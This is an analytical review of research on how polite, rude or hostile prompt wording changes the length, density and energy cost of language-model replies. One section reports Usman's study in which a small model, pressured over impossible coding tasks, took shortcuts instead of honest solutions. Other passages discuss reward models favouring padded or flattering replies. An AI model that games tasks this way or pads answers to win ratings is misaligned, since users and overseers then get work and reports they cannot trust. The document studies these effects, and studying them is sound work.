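In *Prompt Sentiment*, a paper from the company Joyspace AI, Gandhi and Gandhi (2025) make the most direct claim that hostility shortens replies. They wrote positive, neutral and negative versions of 500 prompts and gave them to five models. They report that, for essays and blog posts, replies to positive prompts were 8.1% longer than replies to neutral prompts, and replies to negative prompts were 17.6% shorter.

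These figures are weak evidence. The models included GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Llama 2, all long since replaced. The paper gives no actual lengths, no measure of spread, no significance test and no breakdown by model, so readers cannot tell whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

A prompt can also have negative sentiment without being rude to the assistant. In one of Gandhi and Gandhi's examples, the neutral prompt is "Discuss economic policies in 2024" and the negative one is "Why are 2024 policies failing?" The negative prompt is civil, but it is also a narrower question, which could shorten the answer by itself.

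Apart from that paper, there is little reason to think that rudeness itself shortens replies. Instructions to hurry or to leave things out do shorten them, and rude people often give such instructions. If an insult has an effect of its own, it more likely makes the reply somewhat longer. Replies to the very rude prefix were 7% to 17% longer than replies to the rude one, and impolite users in the cooking simulation got about 50% more words than hyperefficient ones. The looser ban on commentary could also explain the first difference, and the complaints about earlier answers could also explain the second. The voice study, which had no insults, found no clear change in either direction. None of these experiments measured how reply length changes when only an insult is added to a request.

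There is even less evidence about what fills the longer replies. Apologies, an obvious candidate, were rare in the voice study. In Flash Lite's printed replies, the extra text was mostly second attempts, checks and guesswork, but these were long replies to a neutral prompt. Only the cooking simulation included a count of the information given to rude users, and most of the extra words they received added little new information.

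## Differences between models and between languages

In the first systematic test of tone and reply length, *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked chat models to summarise 500 news articles in each of English, Chinese and Japanese. They wrote the request at eight levels of politeness, from abusive (level 1) to deferential (level 8), and had native speakers rank the versions to check the order. They always asked for two or three sentences. They tested five models, all since replaced by newer ones: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in all three languages, Llama 2 70B in English, ChatGLM3-6B in Chinese and Swallow 70B in Japanese.

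In English, summaries mostly got shorter as the request got less polite. GPT-4 wrote 68 words on average at level 8 and 59 at level 4, a plain command. GPT-3.5 went from 64 to 59 and Llama 2 from 84 to 76. Llama 2's summaries then lengthened to 83 words at level 1. Yin and colleagues describe a similar late rise for GPT-3.5, but in their figures the rise comes at level 2, a curt order without an insult, where summaries averaged 60 words. At level 1 they averaged only 56. GPT-4's summaries lengthened slightly at the end, from 58 words to 61.

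Overlap with human-written reference summaries hardly changed. Every English score was between 19 and 24 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. If the researchers used the common version of ROUGE-L and the references averaged about 50 words, GPT-4's summaries shared about 12 words with the reference at both level 8 and level 2, although the summaries from polite prompts were ten words longer. The extra words may still have included facts that the reference left out.

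### One "please" in three languages

The polite requests also had a looser length limit. Level 8 reads "You don't need to write longer than that", which permits a longer summary, while level 4 reads "Don't write longer than that". This wording could explain much of the difference between the two levels.

The table uses the published averages to compare levels 5 and 1 with the direct request at level 4. Level 1 adds an insult and a threat about what will happen if the summary is too long. Levels 5 and 4 are much better matched. In English, level 5 adds "please" twice and joins two sentences with "and". In Chinese and Japanese, the two levels differ only in the equivalent polite words.

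| Language | Model | "Please" against direct | Insult and threat against direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-3.5 | −7% | −5% |
| English | GPT-4 | +11% | +3% |
| English | Llama 2 70B | +3% | +9% |
| Chinese | GPT-3.5 | −11% | +9% |
| Chinese | GPT-4 | 0% | −20% |
| Chinese | ChatGLM3-6B | −3% | +10% |
| Japanese | GPT-3.5 | +3% | +50% |
| Japanese | GPT-4 | −6% | +3% |
| Japanese | Swallow 70B | −4% | −27% |

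"Please" has no consistent effect on reply length in Yin and colleagues' data. GPT-4 wrote more after it in English and less in Japanese, and GPT-3.5 did the reverse. The nine changes average a 1.6% reduction, close to the 2.5% that Alavi and colleagues found on GPT-4-Turbo, but this may be a coincidence. Yin and colleagues used one wording per politeness level and don't report how much lengths varied, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

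Six of the nine average summary lengths went up, although the threat was against writing too much and should have shortened them. This fits the earlier suggestion that an insult is more likely to lengthen a reply than to shorten it. Llama 2 often refused a different task at level 1, but its overlap scores for summaries stayed steady, so refusals probably don't explain its longer summaries.

Yin and colleagues offer cultural explanations, which are conjecture. They suggest that English training data links both formal instructions and heated arguments with long texts, and that GPT-4, as the better model, restrains its tendency to "argue". ChatGLM3 wrote the most when Chinese prompts were very polite or very rude, and reply length changed little in between, perhaps, they suggest, because Chinese speakers pay little attention to moderate differences in politeness. In Japanese, summaries often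 got longer again around the middle levels of politeness. They compare this to shop staff, who use honorific language even with customers who speak casually.

The same Chinese insult lengthened GPT-3.5's summaries and shortened GPT-4's, which a shared cultural norm doesn't easily explain. Verb endings may offer a simpler explanation for the Japanese results. The researchers measured length in characters, and polite Japanese verb endings are usually longer than plain ones, so a reply in a more formal style would be longer without containing more information.

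### The PLUM study

Mehta and colleagues' experiment of April 2026 used more models and tones, and also varied the earlier conversation. They released a collection of 1,500 prompts called PLUM, with 100 prompts for each of five tones in each of English, Hindi and Spanish. A language model drafted the prompts, and fluent speakers revised them and checked that the rude ones were plausible in each culture. The tones are friendly, apologetic, direct, condescending and mocking ("Seriously? You don't already know how quantum entanglement works? Explain it."). Five models answered every prompt three times, once with no earlier conversation, once after polite turns and once after rude turns, which produced 22,500 replies.

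Mehta and colleagues gave each reply a composite score, the unweighted average of eight automatic scores from 0 to 1. The eight cover coherence, grammar, depth, relevance to the prompt, continuity with earlier turns, absence of toxicity, conciseness and readability. The table gives each model's lowest and highest composite scores and the tone that produced each.

| Model | English | Hindi | Spanish |
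|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 0.586 (friendly) to 0.635 (condescending) | 0.370 (condescending) to 0.523 (direct) | 0.490 (friendly) to 0.620 (mocking) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.567 (friendly) to 0.636 (direct) | 0.515 (apologetic) to 0.571 (friendly) | 0.453 (friendly) to 0.560 (mocking) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.573 (mocking) to 0.626 (friendly) | 0.476 (condescending) to 0.533 (apologetic) | 0.501 (friendly) to 0.539 (mocking) |
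| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.567 (mocking) to 0.643 (direct) | 0.531 (direct) to 0.587 (condescending) | 0.583 (friendly) to 0.643 (mocking) |
| Llama 3 | 0.583 (apologetic) to 0.652 (mocking) | 0.506 (friendly) to 0.630 (apologetic) | 0.490 (friendly) to 0.583 (mocking) |

These summary figures from the paper don't always match its detailed tables. For example, DeepSeek's summary figure for mocking Spanish prompts is 0.643, but the detailed results average 0.558.

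In Mehta and colleagues' study, friendly English prompts scored lowest of all the tones when averaged across the five models (0.595) and direct ones scored highest (0.628), although according to the abstract, polite prompts raise quality by up to 11%. The paper's significance test found no reliable effect of tone in English or Hindi. In Spanish, tone accounted for 24.5% of the variation in scores, and mocking prompts beat friendly ones by 0.068. Mehta and colleagues attribute this to a preference for direct, expressive speech in Spanish, but plain direct prompts did not significantly beat friendly ones there.

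### Why the composite doesn't measure density

The Spanish result shows that the composite would be a misleading measure of informational density. Mocking prompts had the best composite score and friendly prompts the worst, a difference of 0.068. Depth accounts for 0.060 of that difference, because it has a weight of one eighth and averaged 0.56 for mocking prompts and 0.08 for friendly ones across all the Spanish conditions. Conciseness, the score closest to density, was 0.13 for mocking prompts and 0.26 for friendly ones.

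Conciseness has little influence on the composite in any case, since doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.0125.

Nine of the 25 average depth scores for Hindi prompts with no earlier conversation are exactly zero. One of them is DeepSeek's score for friendly prompts, which rises to 0.920 after polite turns. An average of zero would mean that none of the 100 replies had any measurable variety, so the measure probably failed.

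Comparisons between languages are no more reliable, because the software that scored grammar, toxicity and readability was built largely for English. With no earlier conversation, replies averaged about 0.94 for absence of toxicity in English and 0.50 in Hindi. This difference accounts for roughly three fifths of the gap between the two languages' composite scores. It is much more likely that the detector scored Hindi inaccurately than that all five models became so much more offensive in it.

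### Polite and rude earlier turns

In English, all five models had their highest composite scores after polite turns. The gap between scores after polite and rude turns ranged from 0.009 for GPT-4o mini to 0.061 for Llama 3, and the overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.020). Mehta and colleagues call this "conversational inertia", meaning that the tone set early in a conversation tends to persist. In Hindi and Spanish, the average scores after polite and rude turns differed by less than 0.005.

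A comparison with the no-conversation condition is harder to interpret because one of the eight scores measures how similar a reply is to the user's earlier questions, and that condition has none.

The composite can also hide large changes. Claude's composite in English barely changed, from 0.620 after polite turns to 0.609 after rude ones, but its average depth fell from 0.69 to 0.29 and its conciseness rose from 0.22 to 0.40. Taken at face value, these scores mean that Claude wrote more compactly and on fewer topics after rude turns. Gemini's conciseness also rose, GPT-4o mini's didn't change, and DeepSeek's and Llama's fell. The study doesn't show that rude earlier turns generally make replies denser or more padded.

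### Tests on models from 2026

As of early December 2026, figures on how reply length varies with tone are hard to find for the current GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 families. Most published tests of slightly older models are informal or measure something else.

A blog post, *Does it matter if you're polite to Claude?*, describes 500 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on five coding, planning and research tasks. Friendly and polite wording lengthened the output by 10% to 20%. A "rude" version shortened it by 25% to 30%, but it included the instruction "No explanations, no disclaimers, no fluff", which is a length cue. A hostile version had no such cue, but called the model's last answer useless and told it not to "screw it up". With the hostile wording, Sonnet's output was 17% shorter than with neutral wording, while Opus's was 30% longer.

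According to the post, Opus used the extra length for explanation, caveats and defensive comments in the code. On the task that asked for a plan followed by code, its plan got shorter relative to the code. These details are plausible, but the post also reports that friendly wording produced the longest output on both models, which doesn't fit a 30% increase for hostile wording on Opus. The hostile message refers to a failed answer that didn't exist, and the two models may have responded to that differently.

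The largest reported effect is on GPT-5.2. *LLM Politeness Study* (aklodhi98), an informal test of creative writing on five models, reports that its replies averaged 53 words for hostile prompts and 162 for polite ones. The other four models (a Claude, a Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek) reportedly showed consistent "effort" whatever the tone. The study made 625 calls, only about 125 per model, spread over several tones. A reduction of two thirds is far outside the range of most other studies and needs replication before anyone relies on it.

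In *Does being rude to AI work?*, Bennett (2026) compared polite, neutral and hostile prompts on six models for Arize, which sells tools for testing AI systems. Rude prompts appeared to reduce token use, but much of the reduction disappeared once Bennett separated tone from instructions to keep answers short. This supports interpreting the seven-tone experiment the same way, because its rude prefixes also included instructions to be brief.

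Tone can also change how much hidden reasoning a model does while the visible reply stays the same length. In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, Zhang and Li (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, score how relevant a passage was to a search query, in a fixed output format. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 120% more reasoning tokens on rude prompts than on neutral ones, even though one of the rude prompts said "Don't waste my time with explanations". The extra reasoning didn't help, since Gemini's scores agreed least with human judgements after rude prompts.

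Jagannathan and Mirchandani (2026), in *Impact of User Tonalities on Coding AI Model Performance and Behavior*, tested Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen 3.5 and CodeGemma. They report correctness, sycophancy and defensiveness by tone, but their summary of results does not cover reply length.

### The models side by side

The next table lists the length effects from all the studies that report them by tone. Percentages are relative to each study's neutral or direct condition unless otherwise noted. In the exam-question rows, the first rudeness figure is for the "rude" prefix and the second is for "very rude".

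| Model | Source | Task | Polite | Rude or hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Yin and colleagues, 2024 | English summaries | −7% | −5% |
| GPT-4 | Yin and colleagues, 2024 | English summaries | +11% | +3% |
| Llama 2 70B | Yin and colleagues, 2024 | English summaries | +3% | +9% |
| Five older models, pooled | Gandhi and Gandhi, 2025 | Essays and blog posts | +8% (positive) | −18% (negative) |
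| GPT-4-Turbo | Alavi and colleagues, 2025 | Real user requests | −2.5% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B | Elsweiler and colleagues, 2026 | Simulated cooking help, against hyperefficient users | +18% to +26% | +47% to +55% |
| GPT-4o | Kumar and Dobariya, 2026 | Exam questions | +3% | −17%, −4% |
| GPT-5-nano | Kumar and Dobariya, 2026 | Exam questions | +12% | −1%, +5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kumar and Dobariya, 2026 | Exam questions | +17% | −9%, 0% |
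| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Kumar and Dobariya, 2026 | Exam questions | +80% | +35%, +49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | *Does it matter if you’re polite to Claude?*, 2026 | Coding, planning and research | +10% to +20% | −17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | *Does it matter if you’re polite to Claude?*, 2026 | Coding, planning and research | +10% to +20% | +30% |
| GPT-5.2 | aklodhi98, undated | Creative writing | No neutral figure | 67% shorter than polite |
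| Eight speech models | Luo and colleagues, 2026 | Writing to a specification | Not tested | No detectable change (frustrated wording) |

Most of the figures for polite wording are increases, but several of them could be explained by length cues in the exam prefixes and the polite cooks' extra questions. The study with the best control over wording, on GPT-4-Turbo, found a small decrease. The figures for rude wording include both increases and decreases, and differ in direction even between two models from the same company.

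### Are newer or larger models steadier?

The reply lengths measured by Yin and colleagues don't show better models ignoring tone, although the researchers suggest something like this about GPT-4. In English, GPT-4's longest average reply across tones was 17% longer than its shortest, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5 and 10% for Llama 2. In Chinese, the gap was 39% for GPT-4 and 21% for ChatGLM3-6B, by far the smallest model of known size in the study. Japanese was the only language in which GPT-4's reply length varied least of the models tested.

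Later comparisons also don't show clearly whether larger or newer models are steadier. Gemini 2.5 Flash varied less than the lighter Flash Lite, which suggests that larger models are steadier, but a few extremely long replies may have inflated the Flash Lite figures. GPT-5-nano varied proportionally less than the older GPT-4o, but it is the smallest model of its generation, and its token counts probably include hidden reasoning. Opus 4.7 is newer than Sonnet 4.5 and from a more capable line, but the hostile message changed its replies more.

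Comparing models across studies doesn't help much, because the studies also differ in task, prompts and baseline. For example, a summary limited to three sentences can lengthen much less than an explanation of an exam question. Companies also rarely disclose model sizes, and a newer model usually differs from its predecessor in training and default style as well as capability.

The same model can give different results when the wording changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash was least accurate with neutral prompts in Dobariya and Kumar's earlier experiment, but most accurate with them in the July experiment, which used new prefixes. Zhang and Li tested the effect of wording by writing three versions of each tone. For five of their eight models, relevance judgements varied more between versions of the same tone than between tones. One deferential version cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's agreement with human judges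 from 0.45 to 0.27, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two other versions that an automatic classifier rated equally polite did not reduce agreement in this way.

Those results concern accuracy and agreement, but most of the length studies also used a single wording per tone and could have the same weakness. To test whether models are getting steadier, researchers would need to give the same requests, in several wordings of each tone, to several generations of one family, such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-6. They would also need to repeat this with large and small models within a generation.

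## Why tone could change how much a model says

Studies disagree on whether a given tone makes replies longer or shorter. Engagement-seeking users in the cooking simulation got up to 89% more words than hyperefficient ones, while GPT-4-Turbo's replies to polite requests were 2.5% shorter than its replies to direct ones. GPT-4o wrote 22% less after a rude prefix than after a very polite one. A hostile message lengthened Claude Opus 4.7's output by 30% but shortened Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Length cues and extra questions probably account for much of these differences. Five explanations could account for whatever effect tone has by itself, and more than one could be true.

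### Association in training text

A model trained to predict text learns what usually follows a given piece of text. If people on forums write longer answers to courteous questions, a courteous prompt will make a long answer more probable, even if the model has no representation of the person asking. Quarrels also tend to be long, so an insult might have the same effect. Yin and colleagues suggested something similar for English.

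UNU's *The Politeness Paradox* uses the same idea to explain why direct prompts might get more accurate answers. Textbooks, technical documentation and code tend to be concise and imperative, so direct wording could lead a model to answer in a precise, factual style. This is also a guess about what the training text contains, and it can fit almost any result until somebody measures that text.

Because a model conditions on the whole prompt, measuring the link between courtesy and answer length in training text would require comparing questions with the same content. Courteous forum questions might get long answers only because courteous people describe their problems in more detail. If so, a good predictor would base the length of the answer on the detail, and adding "please" to a bare question would change very little. None of the tone studies made this comparison, although some developers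 publish their training text.

If association is the cause, the effect should already appear in a base model, one with no instruction tuning or preference training. It should also vary between languages and kinds of text, and models trained on similar text should change in the same direction. The evidence so far counts against the last prediction, since the same Chinese insult lengthened GPT-3.5's summaries and shortened GPT-4's. The two models may have learned from different text, which OpenAI doesn't publish, but differences in later training seem at least as likely to explain this.

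Kumar and Dobariya attribute tone sensitivity to RLHF, which they describe as exposing models to vast quantities of dialogue between people. That description fits the initial training better than RLHF. An association learned from human dialogue should therefore appear before RLHF begins.

### Inference about the user

Courtesy may also be evidence about what the user wants. A person who asks for help understanding something probably wants to learn, and a person who types three words may want a quick answer. If u stands for a type of user, the expected length of the reply is

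Σ P(u | message) × L(u),

where L(u) is the length that suits that type. Suppose a model would write 300 words for someone who wants to learn and 100 for someone in a hurry. If courtesy raises the probability of a learner from 50% to 60%, the average reply grows from 200 words to 220.

If a model infers what the user wants rather than relying on simple association, it should respond to any evidence of the user's wishes, however it is worded. "My train leaves in two minutes" should shorten a reply even if the user says it politely. Once the user states the length they want, tone should have little further effect on length.

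Conversations contain evidence of what users want. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classified user messages in WildChat and found that 26.5% retried a request and gave feedback on the previous answer. It also identified some users' preferences about informativeness, expertise and tone. But feedback such as "shorter, please" is much clearer evidence than a user's politeness or tone.

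Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested whether explicit requests predict what a person values. They reanalysed ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 model replies in late 2023, on a scale of 1 to 100. Ratings were 5.56 points higher per standard deviation of reply length. This difference was smaller for people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations. A one-standard-deviation shift towards such requests reduced it by 0.78 points. This is some reason for a model with access to these requests to write less for that person. Chen and colleagues did not test whether polite people reward length more than curt ones, but the same data could be used to test this.

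In *Can Polite Prompts Lead to Higher-Quality LLM Responses?*, Zhao and Ming (2025) compare the quality of replies to polite and impolite prompts. They discuss politeness in terms of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want. A difference in quality would be compatible with a model having this ability, but a learned association between politeness and reply quality could produce it just as well.

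The voice experiment provides some evidence against the inference explanation, since its models often detected frustration without changing how much they wrote. This isn't decisive, because a frustrated user might want a shorter answer or a more thorough one. Urgent wording did shorten replies, but perhaps only because it contained cues about length.

### Accommodation

People in conversation tend to become more alike in vocabulary, grammar and turn length, mostly without noticing. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) tested whether models do this too. The researchers gave each model at least the first five turns of an everyday dialogue, film script or radio interview, and had it write the next speaker's lines. They tested 16 versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 3, half base models and half instruction-tuned.

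Length was one of their four measures. The others were the use of function words such as pronouns and articles, the repetition of proper nouns, and the share of new words. If the previous turn has a words and the reply has b, their score for length is

1 − |a − b| / (a + b),

which is 1 when the turns are equally long and close to 0 when one is much longer. Models matched length significantly better than randomly chosen lines did in 81.25% of the 48 combinations of model and dataset. In 62.5%, they matched it better than the people in the original dialogues.

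These two percentages may be wrong. The published length scores for film scripts and radio interviews are identical to five decimal places for all 16 models, so one set was almost certainly copied by mistake. If the error also went into the summary, a third of the comparisons are unreliable.

Instruction-tuned models generally matched their partners less than base models did, but the results for length were mixed. In the everyday dialogues, tuning reduced length matching in three of the four Gemma sizes and increased it in two of the four Llama sizes. The researchers suggest that matching comes from the initial training, because models learn from whole documents, which keep a consistent style and often have a single author. People adapt to their conversation partners for social reasons, but similar behaviour in a model may have a different cause.

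This is hard to apply to chat. The researchers capped replies at 40 tokens, and turns in the everyday dialogues averaged about 13 words. A chat model that answers a 20-token question with 490 tokens scores only 0.08 on their measure of length matching. If it matched length closely, most of its answers would be useless.

Length matching might also take a weaker form, in which a longer message draws a slightly longer reply. But in the WildChat rewrites, the polite versions were slightly longer than the direct ones and drew shorter replies. Length matching can't explain much of the seven-tone experiment either, because its prefixes were all of similar length.

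Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied real conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in eight languages from WildChat. The measure was how much more often one side used a kind of word when the other side had just used it:

P(reply uses it | message uses it) − P(reply uses it).

In English, the average for function words was 0.068 for the models and 0.035 for the users, and for common nouns it was 0.442 and 0.141. The models also matched more than the users did in the other seven languages, and there was no consistent trend over a conversation. The noun figures are partly expected, since an answer has to name the topic it was asked about, and long replies have more room to repeat the user's nouns. The study didn't measure length or compare base models with tuned ones.

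There is good evidence that models match a user's style, but less evidence that this changes the length of a chat reply. It would most plausibly do so through courteous or curt wording. A model may answer a thank-you with "you're welcome", and clipped sentences with clipped sentences. Mehta and colleagues describe a study by Quan and Chen in which ChatGPT's answers to impolite prompts were both shorter and less positive, as we would expect if the model were matching style. The longer replies to insults in some other experiments don't fit this explanation, unless the model was matching the usual length of a quarrel.

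### Preference training

Training on people's preferences could make replies longer in general. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Singhal and colleagues, in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. A likely reason, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), is that raters find complex answers hard to evaluate and length looks like thoroughness.

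The ratings that Chen and colleagues studied fit this explanation. People rated longer replies as more factual. A rough measure of density, the count of numbers and capitalised words per 100 words, was almost unrelated to how factual a reply seemed. However, the median reply was 57 words long, and the preference for longer replies may not extend to replies of 500 words.

The strength of the preference varies with who is judging. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) scored how closely raters' choices followed particular traits, from −1 (always against) to 1 (always for). For "more verbose", the scores were 0.30 and 0.32 for two sets of expert ratings, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested replies padded without added substance and found that automatic judges preferred the padded version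 60.1% of the time, where indifference would give 50%.

In some datasets, the preference for longer replies is weak. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen replies averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of under 2%. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model picked the longest of five replies for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Preferring longer replies is also sometimes justified. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that a thorough explanation can deserve a higher rating, and that users sometimes ask for one.

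Newer reward models may even penalise length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using correct answers of about 171 words and padded versions of about 477. An older model favoured the padded versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the bias towards length, penalised them, sometimes enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A chat model's tendency to write at length may therefore depend on when its developer trained it and with which reward model.

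A general preference for longer replies can't make reply length differ by tone, but it could enlarge an existing difference. If training made every reply 50% longer, a gap of 10 words between tones would become 15.

The reward for length could create a gap between tones where none existed only if it depended on tone. Some evidence suggests that it depends on context. Chen and colleagues found that it rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length, and was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics. Polite prompts are slightly longer, but a single "please" adds only a tiny fraction of a standard deviation. Controversial topics may produce heated messages, but the study compared topics, not tones.

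A direct test would be cheap. Researchers could take a short and a long reply to one request, show a reward model both replies after a polite version of the request and again after a rude version, and calculate

[R(long | polite) − R(short | polite)] − [R(long | rude) − R(short | rude)],

where R is the reward model's score. A positive average over many requests would mean that the reward model favours length more after courtesy. An average of zero would mean that its taste for length ignores tone. None of the tone studies reports this test.

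### Extra social content

The simplest explanation is that the model responds to the user's tone as well as the request. It adds thanks when the user thanks it, an apology when the user complains, and reassurance when the user sounds worried. These sentences add words but no nuggets, so the marginal density should be close to zero. Most of the extra text should also come at the beginning or end of the reply.

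This differs from accommodation in what follows an insult. Matching would make the model curt or hostile, whereas social content would make it apologise.

The pleasantries "You're very welcome! I'm happy to help" and "Let me know if you have any other questions" together add 16 words to a reply. In the cooking simulation, hyperpolite users got 15 to 20 more words per recipe step than polite and engaged ones, so pleasantries could account for most of that gap. This would also fit the low marginal density on DeepSeek and Llama. The same phrases would add little to the length of a reply of several hundred words, and they couldn't account for the far larger differences on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

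Preference training may encourage some of these pleasantries. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists a preference for exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", among the known biases of reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that general-purpose models acting as judges preferred flattering replies roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred them about half the time. In the politeness ratings that Findeis and colleagues analysed, people discussing controversial subjects preferred more polite replies. These findings don't show whether a polite user gets more pleasantries than a rude one.

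In the voice experiment, frustrated wording didn't noticeably increase apologies, but the tasks left little room for small talk. Social content therefore remains a good explanation for short, chatty exchanges, but not for long answers.

### Claims about the inside of the model

Two studies have looked for the effect of tone in a model's internal calculations. One, by Zarra and Chiheb (2025), concerns attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. The model scores each earlier token for relevance and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. According to Mehta and colleagues, Zarra and Chiheb propose that politeness markers add a bias to these scores, which would shift weight towards some tokens and away from others. Zarra and Chiheb tested 150 pairs of prompts on DistilGPT2 and reported a 14.1% improvement in "linguistic sophistication" for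 the polite prompts.

Adding any word to a prompt changes the attention weights, because they must still add up to 1. "Please" takes some weight from the other tokens, just as "today" would. To show that courtesy has an effect of its own, an experiment needs a control with neutral words of the same length. The reported outcome also isn't length or informational density.

DistilGPT2 is also a poor stand-in for a chat model. It has 82 million parameters, dates from 2019, and was trained only to continue text, not to answer requests. If polite prompts do produce more sophisticated continuations, that fits association or accommodation, since formal text usually continues formally. Because DistilGPT2 had no instruction tuning or preference training, the result is not evidence about the effects of either.

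*Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) used a more recent but very small model, the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. In 160 conversations, Usman gave the model coding tasks that were impossible under the stated rules, then feedback in one of eight styles, including calm, urgency, shame and threat. For each style, Usman averaged the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, and subtracted the average for the calm style. The result is a direction that represents how that style differs from calm.

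Urgency produced the largest internal difference (41.0) but signs of a shortcut in only 15% of runs, while a style called "pressure" produced the smallest difference (24.1) and signs of a shortcut in 55%. The size of an internal change was therefore a poor predictor of its effect on behaviour. The pressure message also included the statement that "a narrow shortcut is acceptable", and this explicit permission could explain the high rate even if emotion had no effect.

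Usman recorded the internal state at the last token of each reply, so the directions may partly reflect what the replies contained or how they ended. Recording the state at the end of the prompt, before the reply began, would have separated the prompt's influence from the reply's.

To test whether the directions affect behaviour, Usman added them to the model's internal state while it chose between an honest option and a shortcut. In the larger, 2-billion-parameter version, adding the pressure direction raised the probability of the shortcut from 51.8% to 58.7%. In the 0.8-billion version, it lowered the probability from 15.8% to 11.8%. Usman used only four test questions, so either result could be due to the particular questions chosen. If the reversal is real, a finding from one small model doesn't apply even to a slightly larger version of it.

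Usman capped replies at 220 tokens and did not study length, so neither study can show how tone affects the length or density of a large chat model's replies. Researchers could test the effect on length in an open-weight chat model by finding the internal direction that separates polite from rude versions of the same request. They would then add or remove that direction while the model writes, and measure the probability that it stops at the end of each paragraph. They would also need to try random directions of the same size, because almost any large disturbance could change when a model stops.

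### Predictions that would separate the explanations

Researchers could run most of the useful tests without access to a model's internal state. For example, they could compare the same model after initial training, after instruction tuning and after preference training. They would have to present the requests to the base model as part of a dialogue, since otherwise it might continue the question instead of answering it.

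Another test is to add courtesy to a request for a reply of a fixed length. If tone only helps the model estimate how much the user wants, stating the length should remove the effect. If tone instead makes the model add pleasantries, they would use up part of the fixed length and leave fewer words for nuggets of information. The table assumes that the prompts are otherwise matched and that tone has some effect.

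| Test | Association | Inference about the user | Accommodation | Preference training | Social content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the three training stages | Effect already present in the base model | Effect probably grows with instruction tuning | Effect strongest in the base model | Effect appears or changes at the last stage | Effect appears mainly after tuning |
| Add courtesy to a request for "about 100 words" | A small effect may remain | Effect disappears | Length holds, but wording still matches | A small effect may remain | Length holds, but nuggets fall |
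| Have a curt user state a wish to learn the subject | Curtness keeps much of its effect | Reply becomes full | Reply stays clipped | Depends on the reward model | Little change |
| Replace the courtesy with neutral words of equal length | Effect disappears | Effect disappears | Any effect of message length remains | Effect disappears | Effect disappears |
| Repeat preference training with a different reward model | Gap between tones mostly remains | Gap mostly remains | Gap mostly remains | Gap changes or reverses | Gap changes if the new model dislikes pleasantries |
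| Delete greetings, thanks and apologies before counting words | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap shrinks slightly | Gap mostly remains | Gap disappears |

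## Energy, price and unequal answers

Adding "please" to a request takes far less computing than making the reply a sentence longer. The prompt's tokens are all available at the start, so the model can process them in one pass, called prefill. It then writes the reply one token at a time, in a phase called decoding, and the processor has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again at each step.

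Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026), in *Small Talk, Big Impact*, measured the energy used in each phase. They took 10,000 conversations that ended with a "thank you" from the user and had Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct answer on one H100, a graphics processor for data centres. They ran each conversation ten times with the reply limited to one token and ten times with it limited to 256. The difference between the two averages gave the energy for decoding.

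A reply to "thank you" used 0.245 watt-hours (Wh) on average, about as much as a 5-watt LED bulb uses in three minutes. The graphics processor used 0.202 Wh of this. The table gives its average power and its fitted time and energy per token.

| | Reading the prompt | Writing the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Average power | 684 W | 293 W |
| Time per token | 0.0003 seconds | 0.026 seconds |
| Energy per token | 0.00006 Wh | 0.0021 Wh |

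Generating an output token draws less power than processing a prompt token but takes about 80 times as long, so it uses about 35 times as much energy. The gap narrows over a whole exchange because the model uses the prompt again at every step of the reply. With a 250-token reply, an additional prompt token adds about 0.00013 Wh in total, a sixteenth of the energy of an output token.

In the WildChat experiment, the polite requests were 2.0 tokens longer than the direct ones, and the replies to them were 12.4 tokens shorter. At the rates above, the longer requests would use about 0.0004 Wh more, and the shorter replies would save about 0.026 Wh. This is only an illustration, since the length effect comes from GPT-4-Turbo and the energy rates come from Llama.

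A "thank you" sent as a separate message uses more energy because it triggers a new reply. For example, a 75-token reply to a 500-token conversation would use about 0.035 Wh for reading and 0.166 Wh for writing, a total close to the study's average for the graphics processor. But Delavande and colleagues did not compare "thank you" with any other closing message, so they measured the energy used by an extra turn, not the effect of politeness. A message such as "next step" would also have triggered a new reply.

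The researchers also tested Mistral-7B and five Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models tended to write longer replies to "thank you", but model size affected energy use more than reply length did.

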